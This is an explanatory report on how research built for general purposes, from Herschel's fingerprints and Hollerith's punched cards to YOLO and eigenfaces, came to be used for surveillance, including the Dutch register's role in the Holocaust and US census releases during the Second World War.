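# Why AI research built for neutral purposes drifts toward surveillance uses

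## What drift toward surveillance means and how it is explained

Drift toward surveillance occurs when a technique developed for a general or unrelated purpose comes to be used to watch and sort people. Police forces, intelligence agencies and companies identify and track people with techniques that often began in population registers, software for marketing or border control, or university research on how computers recognise images. Scholars disagree about how far this drift is accidental, who is responsible for it, and whether anyone could have stopped it in a given case.

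Object detection is one example. An object detector is a program that draws a box around each thing it recognises in a picture and labels it, for instance as "dog", "car" or "person". *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) describes an improved version of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a detector developed at the University of Washington. At its fastest setting, it processed an image in 22 milliseconds, or about 45 images a second, which is faster than the frame rate of ordinary video. Anyone could download the code for free. The paper names no customer, and Redmon and Farhadi hoped that people would use computer vision for "happy, good stuff" such as counting zebras in a national park.

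Police had a use for this kind of software too. People who watch many camera screens at once seldom catch an incident as it happens, and searching recorded footage takes a lot of staff time. *Enhancing Camera Surveillance Using Computer Vision*, a study in the records of the US National Institute of Justice, examined whether computer vision could do both jobs. The Gradient's *How the Police Use AI to Track and Identify You* described state and local police across the United States using video analysis tools, face recognition and licence plate readers with little oversight. Police adopted the technique, but that doesn't mean a given department runs YOLO's own code.

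In February 2020 Joseph Redmon, YOLO's creator, announced that he had stopped doing computer vision research. He cited military applications and privacy concerns, according to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020), and the news item *Code No Evil* quotes him as having seen "the impact my work was having". These uses can't have been a complete surprise to him, since the 2018 paper ends with a sour joke about Google, Facebook and the military as the main employers and funders of the field, and a footnote lists the author's own funders as Google and the US Office of Naval Research. An explanation has to cover both how a general tool became useful to police without its authors intending it, and why they accepted navy money when they half expected something of the sort.

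### Surveillance, neutral purposes and function creep

In this report, surveillance means collecting or analysing data about identifiable people or groups in order to watch, sort, influence or control them. The definition covers companies as well as states. Waelen (2023), in *Computer vision, surveillance, and social control*, includes shop owners looking for thieves, employers checking on staff, and technology firms whose business depends on knowing their users. The definition is neutral and includes speed cameras, which many people welcome. Waelen distinguishes two worries about the state's use of such tools. One is that near-perfect detection would lead to punishment for every trivial breach of the law, and the other is that governments would abuse what they learn.

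Neutral-purpose research is research whose authors name no particular user, or name an aim other than surveillance. This definition depends on what the authors wrote, not on who funded them or what they privately expected, so *YOLOv3* qualifies despite its navy funding. Whether such work is neutral in any deeper sense is disputed.

Function creep is the gradual extension of a system or dataset to uses beyond the one that justified it. Hundreds of publications a year use the phrase, but the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops could find none that analysed it. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative" change in a data-processing system's "proper activity", which is open to dispute for that reason. "Proper activity" is what the system is supposed to do, so calling a change creep requires some idea of the system's rightful purpose. "Transformative"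 means that the new use makes it a different kind of system. If detectives gain access to a health register, for example, the register has become a police tool, however few searches they run. The change is "imperceptible" because each extension looks like another small step in the same direction. Koops argues that creep differs from innovation because people have not properly acknowledged the change as a transformation, and so have not debated it as they should have.

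Others think this makes repurposing sound too exceptional. In *Function creep*, Prins (2011) had already called it an inherent feature of innovation, though one with risks for privacy and data quality. Kornweitz goes further in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, and argues that developers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, so function creep is how these systems operate. Kornweitz adds that a possible use can do harm even if it never happens. When the UN's World Food Programme announced a partnership with Palantir, a US data analytics and defence firm, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would take them for suppliers of data to American agencies, although by the Programme's account Palantir had no access to the aid recipients' personal data.

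Koops could accept most of this, since something can be routine and still go undiscussed. A more serious limit is that the concept fits databases better than it fits papers. A population register has a purpose set by the law or budget that created it, and one can measure departures from that purpose, but a paper on object detection has no such purpose. When police adopt the method, somebody has built a new system rather than extended an old one. Drift toward surveillance therefore covers both the extension of existing systems and the building of new ones from public knowledge, and there is no reason to assume that the same safeguards would work on both.

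### One-to-one and one-to-many matching

Much of the history depends on the difference between verification and identification. Verification, or one-to-one matching, checks whether two samples come from the same person, as when a phone compares the face in front of it with its owner's. Identification, or one-to-many matching, compares one sample with a stored collection, called the gallery, to find out who someone is.

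Modern face recognition uses the same method for verification and identification. A program turns each face image into a list of numbers, called a face embedding, and its developers train it so that embeddings of the same person lie close together. To verify, the system measures the distance between two embeddings and accepts the pair as a match if the distance is below a threshold. To identify, it measures the distance from the unknown face to every face in a gallery of known faces and returns the nearest. Going from unlocking a phone to searching a crowd therefore requires a gallery and someone willing to run the search, but no new science.

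The errors behave very differently, though. Call the false match rate *f*: the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly calls a match. If a person is not in a gallery of *N* faces, and the comparisons are independent of one another, the chance that a search nonetheless produces at least one match is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

If *f* is 1 in 10,000, a figure chosen for illustration, one impostor in 10,000 will get through a locked door. In a search of 10,000 faces, the chance of at least one false match is about 63 per cent, and a search of a million faces will produce about 100 false matches on average. An operator can set a stricter threshold, but the system will then miss more of the people who are in the gallery. A method tested honestly for verification may therefore be unreliable for identifying suspects.

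### The steps from a paper to a use

A technique goes from a published paper to a police officer's screen through a method, data, a product, a buyer, legal permission and daily use. These stages follow only a loose order, and the technique can stall or be diverted at any of them.

How easily a method can be adapted for surveillance depends a lot on how much its developers release. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a range of outputs, from basic results through detailed results, code, datasets and trained networks to easy-to-use tools. Each addition lowers the skill that a user needs. The paper is about misuse of AI research by "attackers", which is not a fair word for every police force, but the same reasoning applies to surveillance. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a publication most benefits those in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable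 enough to apply the knowledge but not to have discovered it. A small firm selling camera software fits that description better than an intelligence agency with its own laboratories. Holding back the code may also delay surveillance uses less than it seems to, because a paper published without code often prompts further work that makes the method easier to apply.

Developers need examples to train the method, and anyone who wants to identify people also needs a gallery of known people to compare against. Someone then has to turn the result into a product that a camera room can run, which is far from automatic. The first question in *Enhancing Camera Surveillance Using Computer Vision* was whether anyone could yet develop specialised applications for law enforcement.

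A buyer has to want the product and have a budget for it. Public bodies buy through procurement, the process of choosing and paying for goods, data or services. This may be an outsider's first chance to ask what the product is for.

Legal limits on reusing data can be strict or weak. Under the purpose limitation rule in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that collects personal data for a stated purpose may not process it in ways incompatible with that purpose. The rule limits function creep less than its wording suggests. Kornweitz points out that it is often unclear what counts as incompatible, and that the broad mandates of police and intelligence agencies let them override the rule in the name of security.

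A technique affects people through its daily use, which can be hard for outsiders to see. In Miami, police used Clearview AI, a commercial face recognition system, to help identify and arrest a protester. The Gradient noted that the police report did not mention the system.

### Five factors that might decide the outcome

Five explanations recur for why some techniques end up in surveillance and others stall on the way. They are hypotheses, and a single well-documented case could cast doubt on any of them.

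1. Whether the method works on people. A detector with "person" among its labels can follow pedestrians on its first day, while a method for predicting the weather cannot. There are degrees here: finding a person in a picture is much less than knowing which person it is.
2. Who pays for the work. A funder can shape the problem, the test data and the measure of success long before anyone writes a paper. Money may also leave no mark on the content, so its influence has to show in the work itself.
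3. Whether someone stores identifiable data centrally. A central store gives a later user one place to go, and one keeper to persuade or compel. Data that stays scattered on people's own devices offers neither.
4. Who can obtain the method or data. Open release, sale to anyone who pays, a licence for academics only and outright secrecy let in very different sets of users.
5. Whether buying and using it needs anyone's permission. If a police department can sign up for a free trial, no council or court will have weighed the matter first.

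The factors interact. A central database matters less if only its keeper can access it, and open release of a method matters less if every useful gallery is restricted. The order in which the factors take effect also matters, because researchers and funders control the earlier ones, while legislatures and purchasing officers mostly encounter the technique at the end.

### Is the tool neutral?

The oldest explanation is that a technique is a tool, and that responsibility lies with whoever uses it. The digital ethics entry *function creep* gives the example of a hammer, which can drive nails or crack a skull. Nobody blames the toolmaker for the cracked skull. This view explains why ecologists and police can use the same detector, and it places the blame on the people who decide to watch others, whom courts and voters can hold accountable. Data mining seems to fit this view well. *The irresistible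 temptation for algorithmic function creep* (Carrigan, 2015) reproduces a passage in which the media scholar Mark Andrejevic quotes a practitioner as saying that the tools for judging credit risk, discovering fraud and spotting disloyal phone customers can also be used against terrorism.

Andrejevic draws the opposite conclusion. If adapting a marketing system to track terrorists takes almost no extra effort, then whoever builds the marketing system has already built most of the tracking system, even without choosing that use, and creep becomes "all but irresistible".

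The political theorist Langdon Winner gave the best-known reply to the neutral-tool view in a 1980 essay, "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" Winner's milder claim is that the design of a particular thing can settle a dispute in a community, whether or not anyone intends it to. For example, University of California researchers developed a mechanical tomato harvester that only large farms could afford, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner attributed this to a long-standing pattern in which research and agribusiness reinforced each other, not to a plot. The stronger claim is that some technologies require, or at least strongly favour, a certain kind of political order. Winner's clearest example was the atom bomb, which needs a tight chain of command. Critics have challenged the essay's evidence, especially its famous story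 that the planner Robert Moses built low bridges on Long Island to keep out buses and the poor people who rode them. The sociologist Bernward Joerges objected that the law already barred buses from those roads.

The milder claim holds even without the bridge example, and it is the useful one here. It draws attention to choices, such as where a system stores its data, that someone who sees tools as neutral would treat as engineering matters. The stronger claim is harder to defend for computer vision. Waelen calls the technology "inescapably connected to surveillance" but also lists healthcare and research among its purposes, so the connection does not mean that surveillance is its only possible use.

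### Collingridge's dilemma

In a 1980 book, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma about when to control a technology. Society can control it in its early stages, but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote the book at length in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. According to the law article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, control becomes harder because people and institutions adjust their behaviour around the technology, and groups with an interest in its survival form and resist change.

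Collingridge proposed ways around the dilemma and didn't mean it as a reason to despair, though readers often take it that way. He recommended keeping several technical options available so that none becomes indispensable, choosing designs that tolerate mistakes and can be changed later, and watching for entrenchment and managing it. Their chief merit is that none requires an accurate forecast. Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work.

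The YOLO story only partly fits Collingridge's dilemma. Redmon and Farhadi wrote in 2018 that they were worried about how their work might be used. Their worry was too general to justify restricting an object detector, so Collingridge could fairly reply that they did not know enough. But they also had little power to act on it. They could choose whether to publish, and Redmon could leave the field, as he later did. What looks like a lack of foresight may partly be a lack of people who have both foresight and the power to act on it.

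### Would it have happened anyway?

Any account of drift is open to the objection that the surveillance use would have come about some other way, whatever the researchers did. The counterfactual test addresses this by asking what the eventual user would have had without the paper, or with a different early design. Shevlane and Dafoe call this "counterfactual possession" and distinguish three routes to it. The user might discover the knowledge independently, get it from others with similar aims, or read it in a paper by another research group.

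The 2018 YOLOv3 paper offers some evidence on whether surveillance uses would have developed without YOLO, because Redmon and Farhadi timed their detector against its rivals. On an older measure of accuracy, YOLOv3 and a detector called RetinaNet scored almost the same, 57.9 against 57.5, but YOLOv3 took 51 milliseconds an image and RetinaNet took 198. Without YOLOv3, a police supplier in 2018 would still have had a good detector, working at about five images a second instead of twenty. The slower speed would have been a handicap for watching live cameras, but for searching recordings it would mostly have meant spending more on computers. Saying only that surveillance uses would have happened anyway leaves out such differences in when they would have happened, what they would have cost and how many buyers could have managed them.

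Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that researchers deciding whether to publish should disregard the third route. If every group reasons that another will publish soon, every group publishes, and each can truthfully say that it made no difference. They would have researchers ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This rule guides decisions but does not settle what would have happened otherwise. A historian who wants to know whether one paper changed anything still has to consider the rival groups that a conscientious author should ignore. A paper may therefore have made no difference to the outcome and still have been the wrong thing to publish.

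## 1858 to 1945: fingerprints, punched cards and population registers

Modern police fingerprinting began as a way to hold people to their contracts. In July 1858 William Herschel, a young British official in Bengal, hired a local man, Rajyadhar Konai, to supply road material. Herschel inked Konai's palm and fingers and pressed them on the back of the agreement. In *The Origin of Finger-Printing*, Herschel (1916) recalled that he only wanted to frighten Konai out of disowning the contract later.

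In the early 1860s, when Bengal's courts were full of disputed leases, Herschel asked the colonial government to require fingerprints on such documents. The government didn't want a new controversy and didn't act on the proposal. A former secretary later pointed out that courts could not have admitted the prints without new legislation. In 1877 Herschel took charge of a district near Calcutta, with control over its courts, jail, deeds office and pensions, and introduced fingerprinting in all of them. Anyone registering a deed printed two fingers on the document and again in a diary book. Prisoners gave prints at sentencing, because convicts sometimes paid substitutes to serve their terms.

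All of these uses verified that a person matched an existing record, but the method could not tell an official who a stranger was. "Call the number up and make him sign," Herschel advised the inspector of jails, who could then compare the print with the one on the warrant.

Even this early work is hard to call neutral. Herschel wanted to stop fraud, but he was also a colonial magistrate who distrusted nearly all the evidence he heard in court, and fingerprinting prisoners to control them is surveillance by any definition. He reported that nobody objected, but he also ran the jail and paid the pensions of the people he was asking.

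### From a print to an index

Herschel's records then became research material. Francis Galton, the English scientist who coined the word "eugenics", hoped that fingerprints would reveal something about heredity and race. In *Finger Prints*, Galton (1892) found no pattern peculiar to any race, but he made the case that the ridges last for life and that two fingers are very unlikely to match in detail (about 1 in 64 billion, by his estimate), both of which police needed to know. Much of the evidence that prints last came from people whose fingers Herschel had inked decades before. In 1892 the local magistrate cut prints out of the old diary book for Galton, so people who had only wanted to register a deed helped to validate a police technique.

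Police still had no good way to find a matching print on file. They wanted to recognise repeat offenders who gave false names, so a file arranged by name didn't help. Comparing a man's prints by eye with every card in a large collection would take far too long. A British committee that examined Galton's method in 1893–94 accepted prints as proof of identity but doubted that his filing system would work for a large collection. It recommended body measurements as the main index instead.

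The Bengal police solved the filing problem a few years later, under their inspector general, Edward Henry. The system is named after Henry, but in *Scientific Racism faced by Indian Fingerprint Scientists during Colonial Rule*, Sodhi and Kaur credit the mathematical formula to two Indian sub-inspectors, Azizul Haque and Hem Chandra Bose.

A clerk takes all ten prints and classes each as an arch, a loop or a whorl. The fingers have numbers, from 1 (right thumb) to 5 (right little finger) and from 6 (left thumb) to 10 (left little finger). A whorl scores 16 points on finger 1 or 2, 8 on finger 3 or 4, 4 on finger 5 or 6, 2 on finger 7 or 8, and 1 on finger 9 or 10. Arches and loops score nothing. The clerk then writes a fraction:

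(1 + total for even-numbered fingers) / (1 + total for odd-numbered fingers).

Someone with whorls on the right index finger, right middle finger and left thumb scores 16 + 4 on the even-numbered fingers and 8 on the odd-numbered ones. Adding one to each total gives 21/9, so the card goes in the pigeonhole with that label.

Each half of the fraction can take 32 values, which gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 pigeonholes. A collection of 100,000 cards would average about 98 per pigeonhole. The cards were spread very unevenly, since everyone without a whorl was filed under 1/1, so clerks divided the crowded pigeonholes further by details such as the number of ridges in a loop. A clerk could now take the prints of a man who refused to give his name, work out the fraction and compare the prints with a small bundle of cards.

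Indexing made fingerprint identification practical. Herschel had been taking usable prints for almost twenty years when he left India in 1878, but the practice had barely spread beyond his district. Once an index existed, the government of India adopted fingerprints for criminal records in 1897, and Scotland Yard followed in 1901. The index required prints from all ten fingers, so police could use it to identify a suspect in custody but not to find the owner of a single print left on a window, which modern fingerprint databases can do.

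Police would probably have adopted fingerprinting even without the work in Bengal. Henry Faulds, a Scottish doctor working in Japan, suggested in 1880 that fingerprints could identify criminals, and Juan Vucetich, a police official in Argentina, began building a separate classification in 1891. Without Herschel and Galton, British police might have waited some years longer, but they would have had a working system to copy.

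### Hollerith's machine

Henry's clerks sorted cards by hand according to one feature of the body. In the United States, the engineer Herman Hollerith built a machine that could sort people by almost any answer recorded in a census. He wanted to save time, because clerks had needed most of the 1880s to tabulate the 1880 census.

For the 1890 census, clerks copied each person's answers onto a card by punching holes in set positions for sex, age group, race, country of birth and occupation. An operator laid the card in a press and pulled down a set of spring-loaded pins. The card stopped each pin unless there was a hole beneath it, in which case the pin went through into a small cup of mercury and closed an electric circuit, which moved a counting dial forward by one. Relays let the operator count combinations, such as married women born in Germany. The current could also open the lid of one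 compartment in a sorting box, where the operator dropped the card for a further count.

Once the cards were punched, answering a second question about the same people took little extra work. But the machine could sort only by what had been punched, and the 1890 card had no name on it, so finding a particular person meant going back to the handwritten census sheets. The difference between counting a group and naming its members matters a great deal in the argument over what the machines did in Nazi Germany.

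Hollerith's company became part of IBM. IBM's German subsidiary, Dehomag, tabulated the Prussian returns of the 1933 census on punched cards with a position for Jewish religion. The census of May 1939 included a supplementary card that recorded whether each of a person's grandparents was Jewish. Later, the SS used punched cards to manage forced labour in some concentration camps.

Historians dispute whether the Nazis used punched-card machines to find their victims. The journalist Edwin Black argued in *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001) that the Nazis owed much of their speed in identifying Jews to punched cards, and that IBM's head office knew enough to share the responsibility. Jutta Wietog, a historian who studied the German censuses of the period, found no proof that officials drew up deportation lists from the 1939 cards. The Gestapo had easier sources, including the membership files of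 Jewish congregations. In Lithuania and the occupied Soviet Union, German units and local helpers murdered most of the Jews they could reach, and did so without tabulating machines. Mass murder therefore didn't require punched cards, though they may well have helped officials plan it.

The case of René Carmille shows how hard it is to judge the people who built such systems. Carmille headed France's wartime statistical service and was an enthusiast for punched cards. Black presents him as a saboteur who kept the Germans from getting a usable list of Jews. In *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001), the statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson are harsher, counting him among the agency heads whose plans for new data collection put vulnerable groups at further risk. Carmille worked for the resistance and died in Dachau in 1945. His resistance work is strong evidence of his own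 intentions, but not of what a successor could have done with his files.

### Registers of "paper people"

Unlike a census, which describes a population on one day, a population register tracks each resident continuously and records their name and current address, so officials can use it to find the members of a particular group. In *The National Census and the New Unified System Introduced in the Netherlands*, the Dutch officials Methorst and Lentz (1936) described their register as a collection of "paper people" who represented the real ones and gave the authorities whatever information they wanted. They intended it to simplify municipal administration and improve social research. Dutch registers had also recorded each person's religion since the nineteenth century, according to the International Institute of Social History's *HSN Data Sources*.

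Belgium, like the Netherlands, had a population register, which it had kept since 1847, three years longer than the Dutch. But according to Joods Monument, a Dutch memorial website, no Belgian law provided for recording who was Jewish. The German occupiers therefore had to order a new register in October 1940, and 42,642 people over fifteen registered. France had no comparable national register, and French authorities made their own files on Jews in 1940 and 1941.

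The Germans defined Jews by their grandparents, so the religion column in the Dutch registers was not enough to identify them. In January 1941 the Germans ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. Croes (2006), in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, reports that hardly anyone refused. Of the 160,820 people who registered, the Nazis classed 140,001 as Jewish. Municipal clerks copied the details onto the ordinary population cards and sent the forms to The Hague, where the inspectorate that J. L. Lentz now headed compiled a special card index of Jews. One copy went to the German office that selected people for deportation.

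Lentz also designed the identity card that every Dutch person over fifteen had to have from April 1941. It had a photograph, a fingerprint and a unique number, and officials later stamped a large "J" on the cards of Jews, according to the Anne Frank House's *The Dutch government makes carrying an identity card compulsory*. The police could use the card index to find out whom to look for and where those people lived, and any policeman could check a passer-by in the street by looking at their identity card.

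The US Army had used a cruder version of this system on the San Carlos reservation in Arizona. After a census in 1884, every Native American man there had to wear a brass tag whose shape showed his tribe and whose number matched an entry in the census books. Seltzer and Anderson quote a memoir in which an officer picked out deer poachers from a line of men by looking only at their tags.

### How much the Dutch register explains

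The Netherlands had the most thorough register and the highest death rate of the three countries. The death figures below come from *The Netherlands*, an essay by the historians Griffioen and Zeller for the Anne Frank House.

| | Netherlands | Belgium | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish population | 140,000 | 66,000 | 320,000 |
| Deaths | about 104,000 | over 25,000 | about 80,000 |
| Death rate | about 74% | about 38% | about 25% |
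| Pre-war population register | yes, with religion | yes, without religion | no national register |
| Wartime registration of Jews | 1941 | from late 1940 | 1940–41 |

Estimates for Belgium vary. The German educational website Lernen aus der Geschichte gives 28,952 murdered out of about 64,000, or 45 per cent, which still leaves a wide gap.

The register is one possible explanation for that gap. The Dutch historian J. C. H. Blom particularly emphasized the efficiency of the Dutch bureaucracy, with its almost complete registration and hard-to-forge identity cards. Seltzer and Anderson add that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and think the best explanation is that many refugees avoided registering.

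Croes tested such explanations by matching surviving municipal lists against a memorial book of the dead. The authorities registered Jews in the same way everywhere, yet 12 per cent survived in Winschoten, 25 per cent in Amsterdam and 52 per cent in Enschede. Croes concluded that registration did not make death inevitable and that the ferocity of the hunt for Jews in hiding deserved more attention. He also found no national difference in survival between Dutch and German Jews, which weakens the argument about refugees.

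This is a good objection to the claim that the register determined people's fate, but Croes draws too strong a conclusion from it. Because the register was the same in every Dutch town, it can't explain why outcomes differed between those towns, but it could still explain why Dutch towns on average did worse than Belgian ones. Testing that requires comparing countries.

That comparison doesn't point to the register as the main cause either. In the summer of 1942 the German police sent written call-up orders to individual Jews in both the Netherlands and Belgium, and about half the recipients in each country ignored them, according to EHRI's *General Introduction Part II*, a teaching text from a European network of Holocaust archives. So the police had names and addresses in Belgium too. After that, violent round-ups in Belgium drove the remaining Jews into hiding, where resistance networks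 could help them. In the Netherlands the German police used temporary exemptions and other deceptions to keep people from hiding, and large networks formed only after the strikes of spring 1943, when most of the victims had already been deported. Griffioen and Zeller give the most weight to the German police's sole control over the Dutch deportations.

In France, a newly created file was enough to make deadly mass arrests possible. In July 1942 French police used lists from the recent registration to arrest almost 13,000 Jews in and around Paris. The files still existed when large-scale arrests stopped that September. The arrests stopped because the Vichy government, under pressure from the churches and the United States, refused to continue them.

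The Dutch register probably led to more deaths, because it made evasion harder and left fewer people off the lists. But nobody has shown how many deaths it caused, and it's hard to see how anyone could separate its effect from that of the police who used it.

### The US census and its confidentiality law

The US census act of 1929 allowed only sworn employees to see individual returns and forbade any use of the information "to the detriment of the person or persons to whom such information relates". At first the Census Bureau upheld the law, repeatedly refusing requests from the FBI. In 1939 the Justice Department and military intelligence agencies proposed opening the records, and the bureau's director, William Lane Austin, helped defeat the plan. According to Anderson and Seltzer in *Discussion*, J. C. Capt replaced Austin in 1941 and within days began working to lift the restrictions.

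Two days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau released the first of a series of tables on people of Japanese ancestry. It could do so because the 1940 census had asked about race, and clerks had put the answers on punched cards. In January 1942 the bureau gave the army counts for census tracts, small areas of a city, and it later provided maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each block. It also sent a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to San Francisco to help with the removal of Japanese Americans.

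None of these tables named anyone. Seltzer and Anderson call such figures "mesodata", meaning statistics for areas small enough to be useful in field operations. Soldiers looking for families could use a count for one block to decide where to go, but a count for the whole of California would not help them. The confidentiality law did little to stop this because it dealt mainly with individual returns, although its clause about detriment could easily have covered such tables. Capt wasn't looking for reasons to refuse. In March 1942 he told Dedrick not to be "hampered by old Bureau habits", and added that the bureau should get public recognition for its work.

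Congress suspended the ban on releasing names through the Second War Powers Act, approved on 27 March 1942, which let the Commerce Department share individual census records with other agencies. For decades the Census Bureau maintained that it had never handed over names. Seltzer and Anderson had no firm evidence that it had in 2001, but in 2007 they found some in Commerce Department files. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* reported that in August 1943 the Treasury Secretary asked, on behalf of the Secret Service, for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The bureau answered within seven days. The disclosure covered 79 people, according to HeraldNet.

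Seltzer thought the speed pointed to "a well-established path". The suspicion is reasonable, but the files show no similar release of Japanese Americans' names elsewhere in the country. The known disclosure also came well after the army had removed Japanese Americans from the West Coast, so the block counts helped the internment more than any known list of names did. The government would very likely have gone ahead without the counts or the lists. Better secrecy might have slowed the round-up and let more people escape it.

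Lentz and Capt both ran data systems built for ordinary administration, and both offered more help than they had to. In the twentieth-century cases they studied, Seltzer and Anderson found that career opportunism and professional zeal mattered more than ideology or fear. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the keeper of a database to protect it, and even Austin, who did protect the census, could do so only while he held the job.

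### Changes after the war

The Dutch authorities removed religion from both the census and the population register soon after the war. France went further in 1978 and banned the computer storage of personal data on racial origins or religious opinions. Leaving an attribute out is the surest protection, but some minority groups need detailed statistics to prove discrimination. The omission also only delays a determined government, which can order a fresh registration, as the occupiers did in Belgium.

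The Netherlands also chose to keep its register decentralised, but this seems to have offered little protection in 1941. The central card index of Jews took months to compile, and the German security police didn't want to wait, so they ordered municipalities to hand over their own lists, province by province. Croes could do his research because many town halls had kept copies of these lists. Keeping files in separate places helps when some of the people who hold them will refuse to cooperate or can't be forced to.

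Congress restored census confidentiality in 1947, but the law still allowed the same kind of use of small-area statistics. In the early 2000s the Census Bureau gave the Department of Homeland Security counts of Arab Americans by postal code, and a bureau official defended the release by saying the figures were already public.

Seltzer and Anderson describe a survey whose organisers took more elaborate precautions. They kept the answers in one file, the names in a second, and the key linking them in a third, which they stored abroad, out of reach of their own country's courts.

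## 1963 to 2014: face recognition research paid for by intelligence and police agencies

An intelligence agency was the customer for the first known attempt to make a computer recognise faces. In January 1963 Woodrow Bledsoe, a mathematician at Panoramic Research in Palo Alto, California, proposed a study of a "simplified face recognition machine". He addressed the proposal, and a longer report in March 1964, to a company called the King-Hurley Research Group. The archive notes published with *A Facial Recognition Project Report* (Bledsoe, 1963) cite a 1978 newspaper article and a 1979 book that both identify King-Hurley as a front for the CIA. When asked for records in 2014, the CIA refused to confirm or deny that it had any.

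A University of Texas memorial to Bledsoe, quoted in History of Information's *Woodrow Bledsoe Originates Automated Facial Recognition*, describes the funder only as an unnamed intelligence agency and says little of the work was published because of that funder. Taylor's *FRT in 'Bloom'* credits the RAND Corporation with the funding instead, but the name on the reports is better evidence.

Bledsoe worked on a detective's task, finding the person in a photograph among a large collection of mug shots. The computer had to pick out a short list that included that person, and the shorter the list, the better the result. A human operator used a stylus and an electronic tablet to mark points such as the pupils, the corners of the eyes and the widow's peak, at a rate of about 40 pictures an hour. The computer then calculated 20 distances from these points, such as the width of the mouth, and returned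 the stored faces with the most similar distances.

A turned or tilted head changes all those distances, so the program first estimated the head's angle and then calculated the distances as seen from the front. This required a three-dimensional model, which Bledsoe derived from measurements of seven real heads. The 1964 report also suggested narrowing the search in stages. The machine might first decide whether the person was male or female, and then whether they were "Oriental".

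The report concluded that recognising a large sample of people was "beyond the state of the art". After Bledsoe left Panoramic in 1966, Peter Hart and others continued the work at the Stanford Research Institute. On more than 2,000 photographs, the computer consistently did better than people at the same task. Taylor describes the photographs as police mug shots and reports that New York State recruited Bledsoe to help with its "mug-file problem". Although the work moved from intelligence agencies to police, its purpose from the start was to identify people.

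### Eigenfaces

Matthew Turk and Alex Pentland, at the MIT Media Lab, took the next big step while working on a problem for Arbitron, a company that wanted to compete with Nielsen in measuring television audiences. Turk (2013) recalled in *Over Twenty Years of Eigenfaces* that Arbitron wanted a box on top of the television that could recognise who was in the living room and ignore the dog.

In *Eigenfaces for Recognition* (1991), Turk and Pentland treated the whole picture as a list of numbers instead of using marked points.

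1. Collect pictures of known people, all the same size and facing the camera. A picture of 128 by 128 pixels is a list of 16,384 brightness values.
2. Average the pictures pixel by pixel, and subtract the average from each one. What remains is how each face differs from the average face.
3. Find the patterns of difference that account for most of the variation. In mathematical terms, these are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix with the largest eigenvalues. On a screen they look like ghostly faces, hence "eigenfaces". With 16 people, Turk and Pentland kept seven.
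4. Describe each known person by seven weights, which give the amount of each eigenface to add to the average to approximate that person's face.
5. Calculate the weights of a new picture and find the known person whose weights are closest. If even the closest is too far away, label the face "unknown".

The covariance matrix in step 3 has 16,384 rows and as many columns, which seems too large for a computer of 1991 to handle directly. The computer can instead work with a matrix of 16 rows and 16 columns. If *A* is the table whose columns are the 16 difference pictures, the covariance matrix is *AA*ᵀ, and any eigenvector *v* of the smaller matrix *A*ᵀ*A* gives an eigenvector *Av* of the large one.

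An invented example with four pixels shows the rest of the arithmetic. Suppose the average face is (100, 100, 100, 100) and the two strongest eigenfaces are (½, ½, −½, −½) and (½, −½, ½, −½). A new picture is (112, 108, 94, 90), which differs from the average by (12, 8, −6, −10). To get each weight, multiply the differences by the eigenface, pixel by pixel, and add up:

*w*₁ = ½ (12 + 8 + 6 + 10) = 18

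*w*₂ = ½ (12 − 8 − 6 + 10) = 4

If the stored weights are (16, 5) for Anna and (−10, 12) for Ben, the new picture is √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.2 from Anna and √(28² + 8²) ≈ 29.1 from Ben. Anna's distance is the smaller and is below the threshold of 5, so the program names her. It also checks that the picture is a face by rebuilding it from the two weights. The rebuilt differences are (11, 7, −7, −11), off by only 1 at each pixel, while a picture of the dog would be off by far more.

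The weights are an early, crude kind of face embedding. Turk and Pentland tried the method on more than 2,500 pictures of 16 people. When the program had to choose one of the 16 every time, it was right for about 96 per cent of pictures if only the lighting changed, 85 per cent if the head turned and 64 per cent if the face was larger or smaller in the frame. A strict threshold could eliminate mistakes, but it left 19 per cent of the pictures unnamed under changed lighting and 60 per cent under changed size.

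The 1991 paper was not neutral-purpose research by its own description. It lists criminal identification as the first use, followed by security systems, film processing and human-computer interaction, and predicts that a working system could "vastly improve criminal identification". It doesn't mention Arbitron among its uses. The patent, *Face recognition system* (Turk and Pentland, 1992), is about television audiences, and describes a camera in the home of a family that has volunteered for a ratings study. This is also surveillance, though a mild kind, because its purpose is to record which identifiable people are watching what. The method in the 1991 paper could also learn an unknown face by itself after seeing it several times, and in a living room those faces would include guests who had not volunteered for the study.

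Turk and Pentland's work is one clear case of drift. They took their central idea from Lawrence Sirovich and Michael Kirby, who in 1987 had looked for a compact way to represent pictures of faces. Using 115 pictures of white men, Sirovich and Kirby found that about 40 standard patterns were enough to reproduce a face with an error of about 2 per cent. Four years later, Turk and Pentland used the numbers that described a picture in this compact form to identify the person in it.

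### FERET: a common test

In the early 1990s, nobody could say which face recognition method was best. *The FERET Evaluation Methodology for Face-Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Moon and colleagues, 1998) reports that many papers claimed success rates above 95 per cent, but usually on fewer than 50 people, and that few groups used the same pictures. The US government responded with FERET (Face Recognition Technology), which the Defense Department's counterdrug technology programme paid for from 1993 to 1997. FERET's stated mission was to develop automatic face recognition that could assist security, intelligence and law enforcement personnel.

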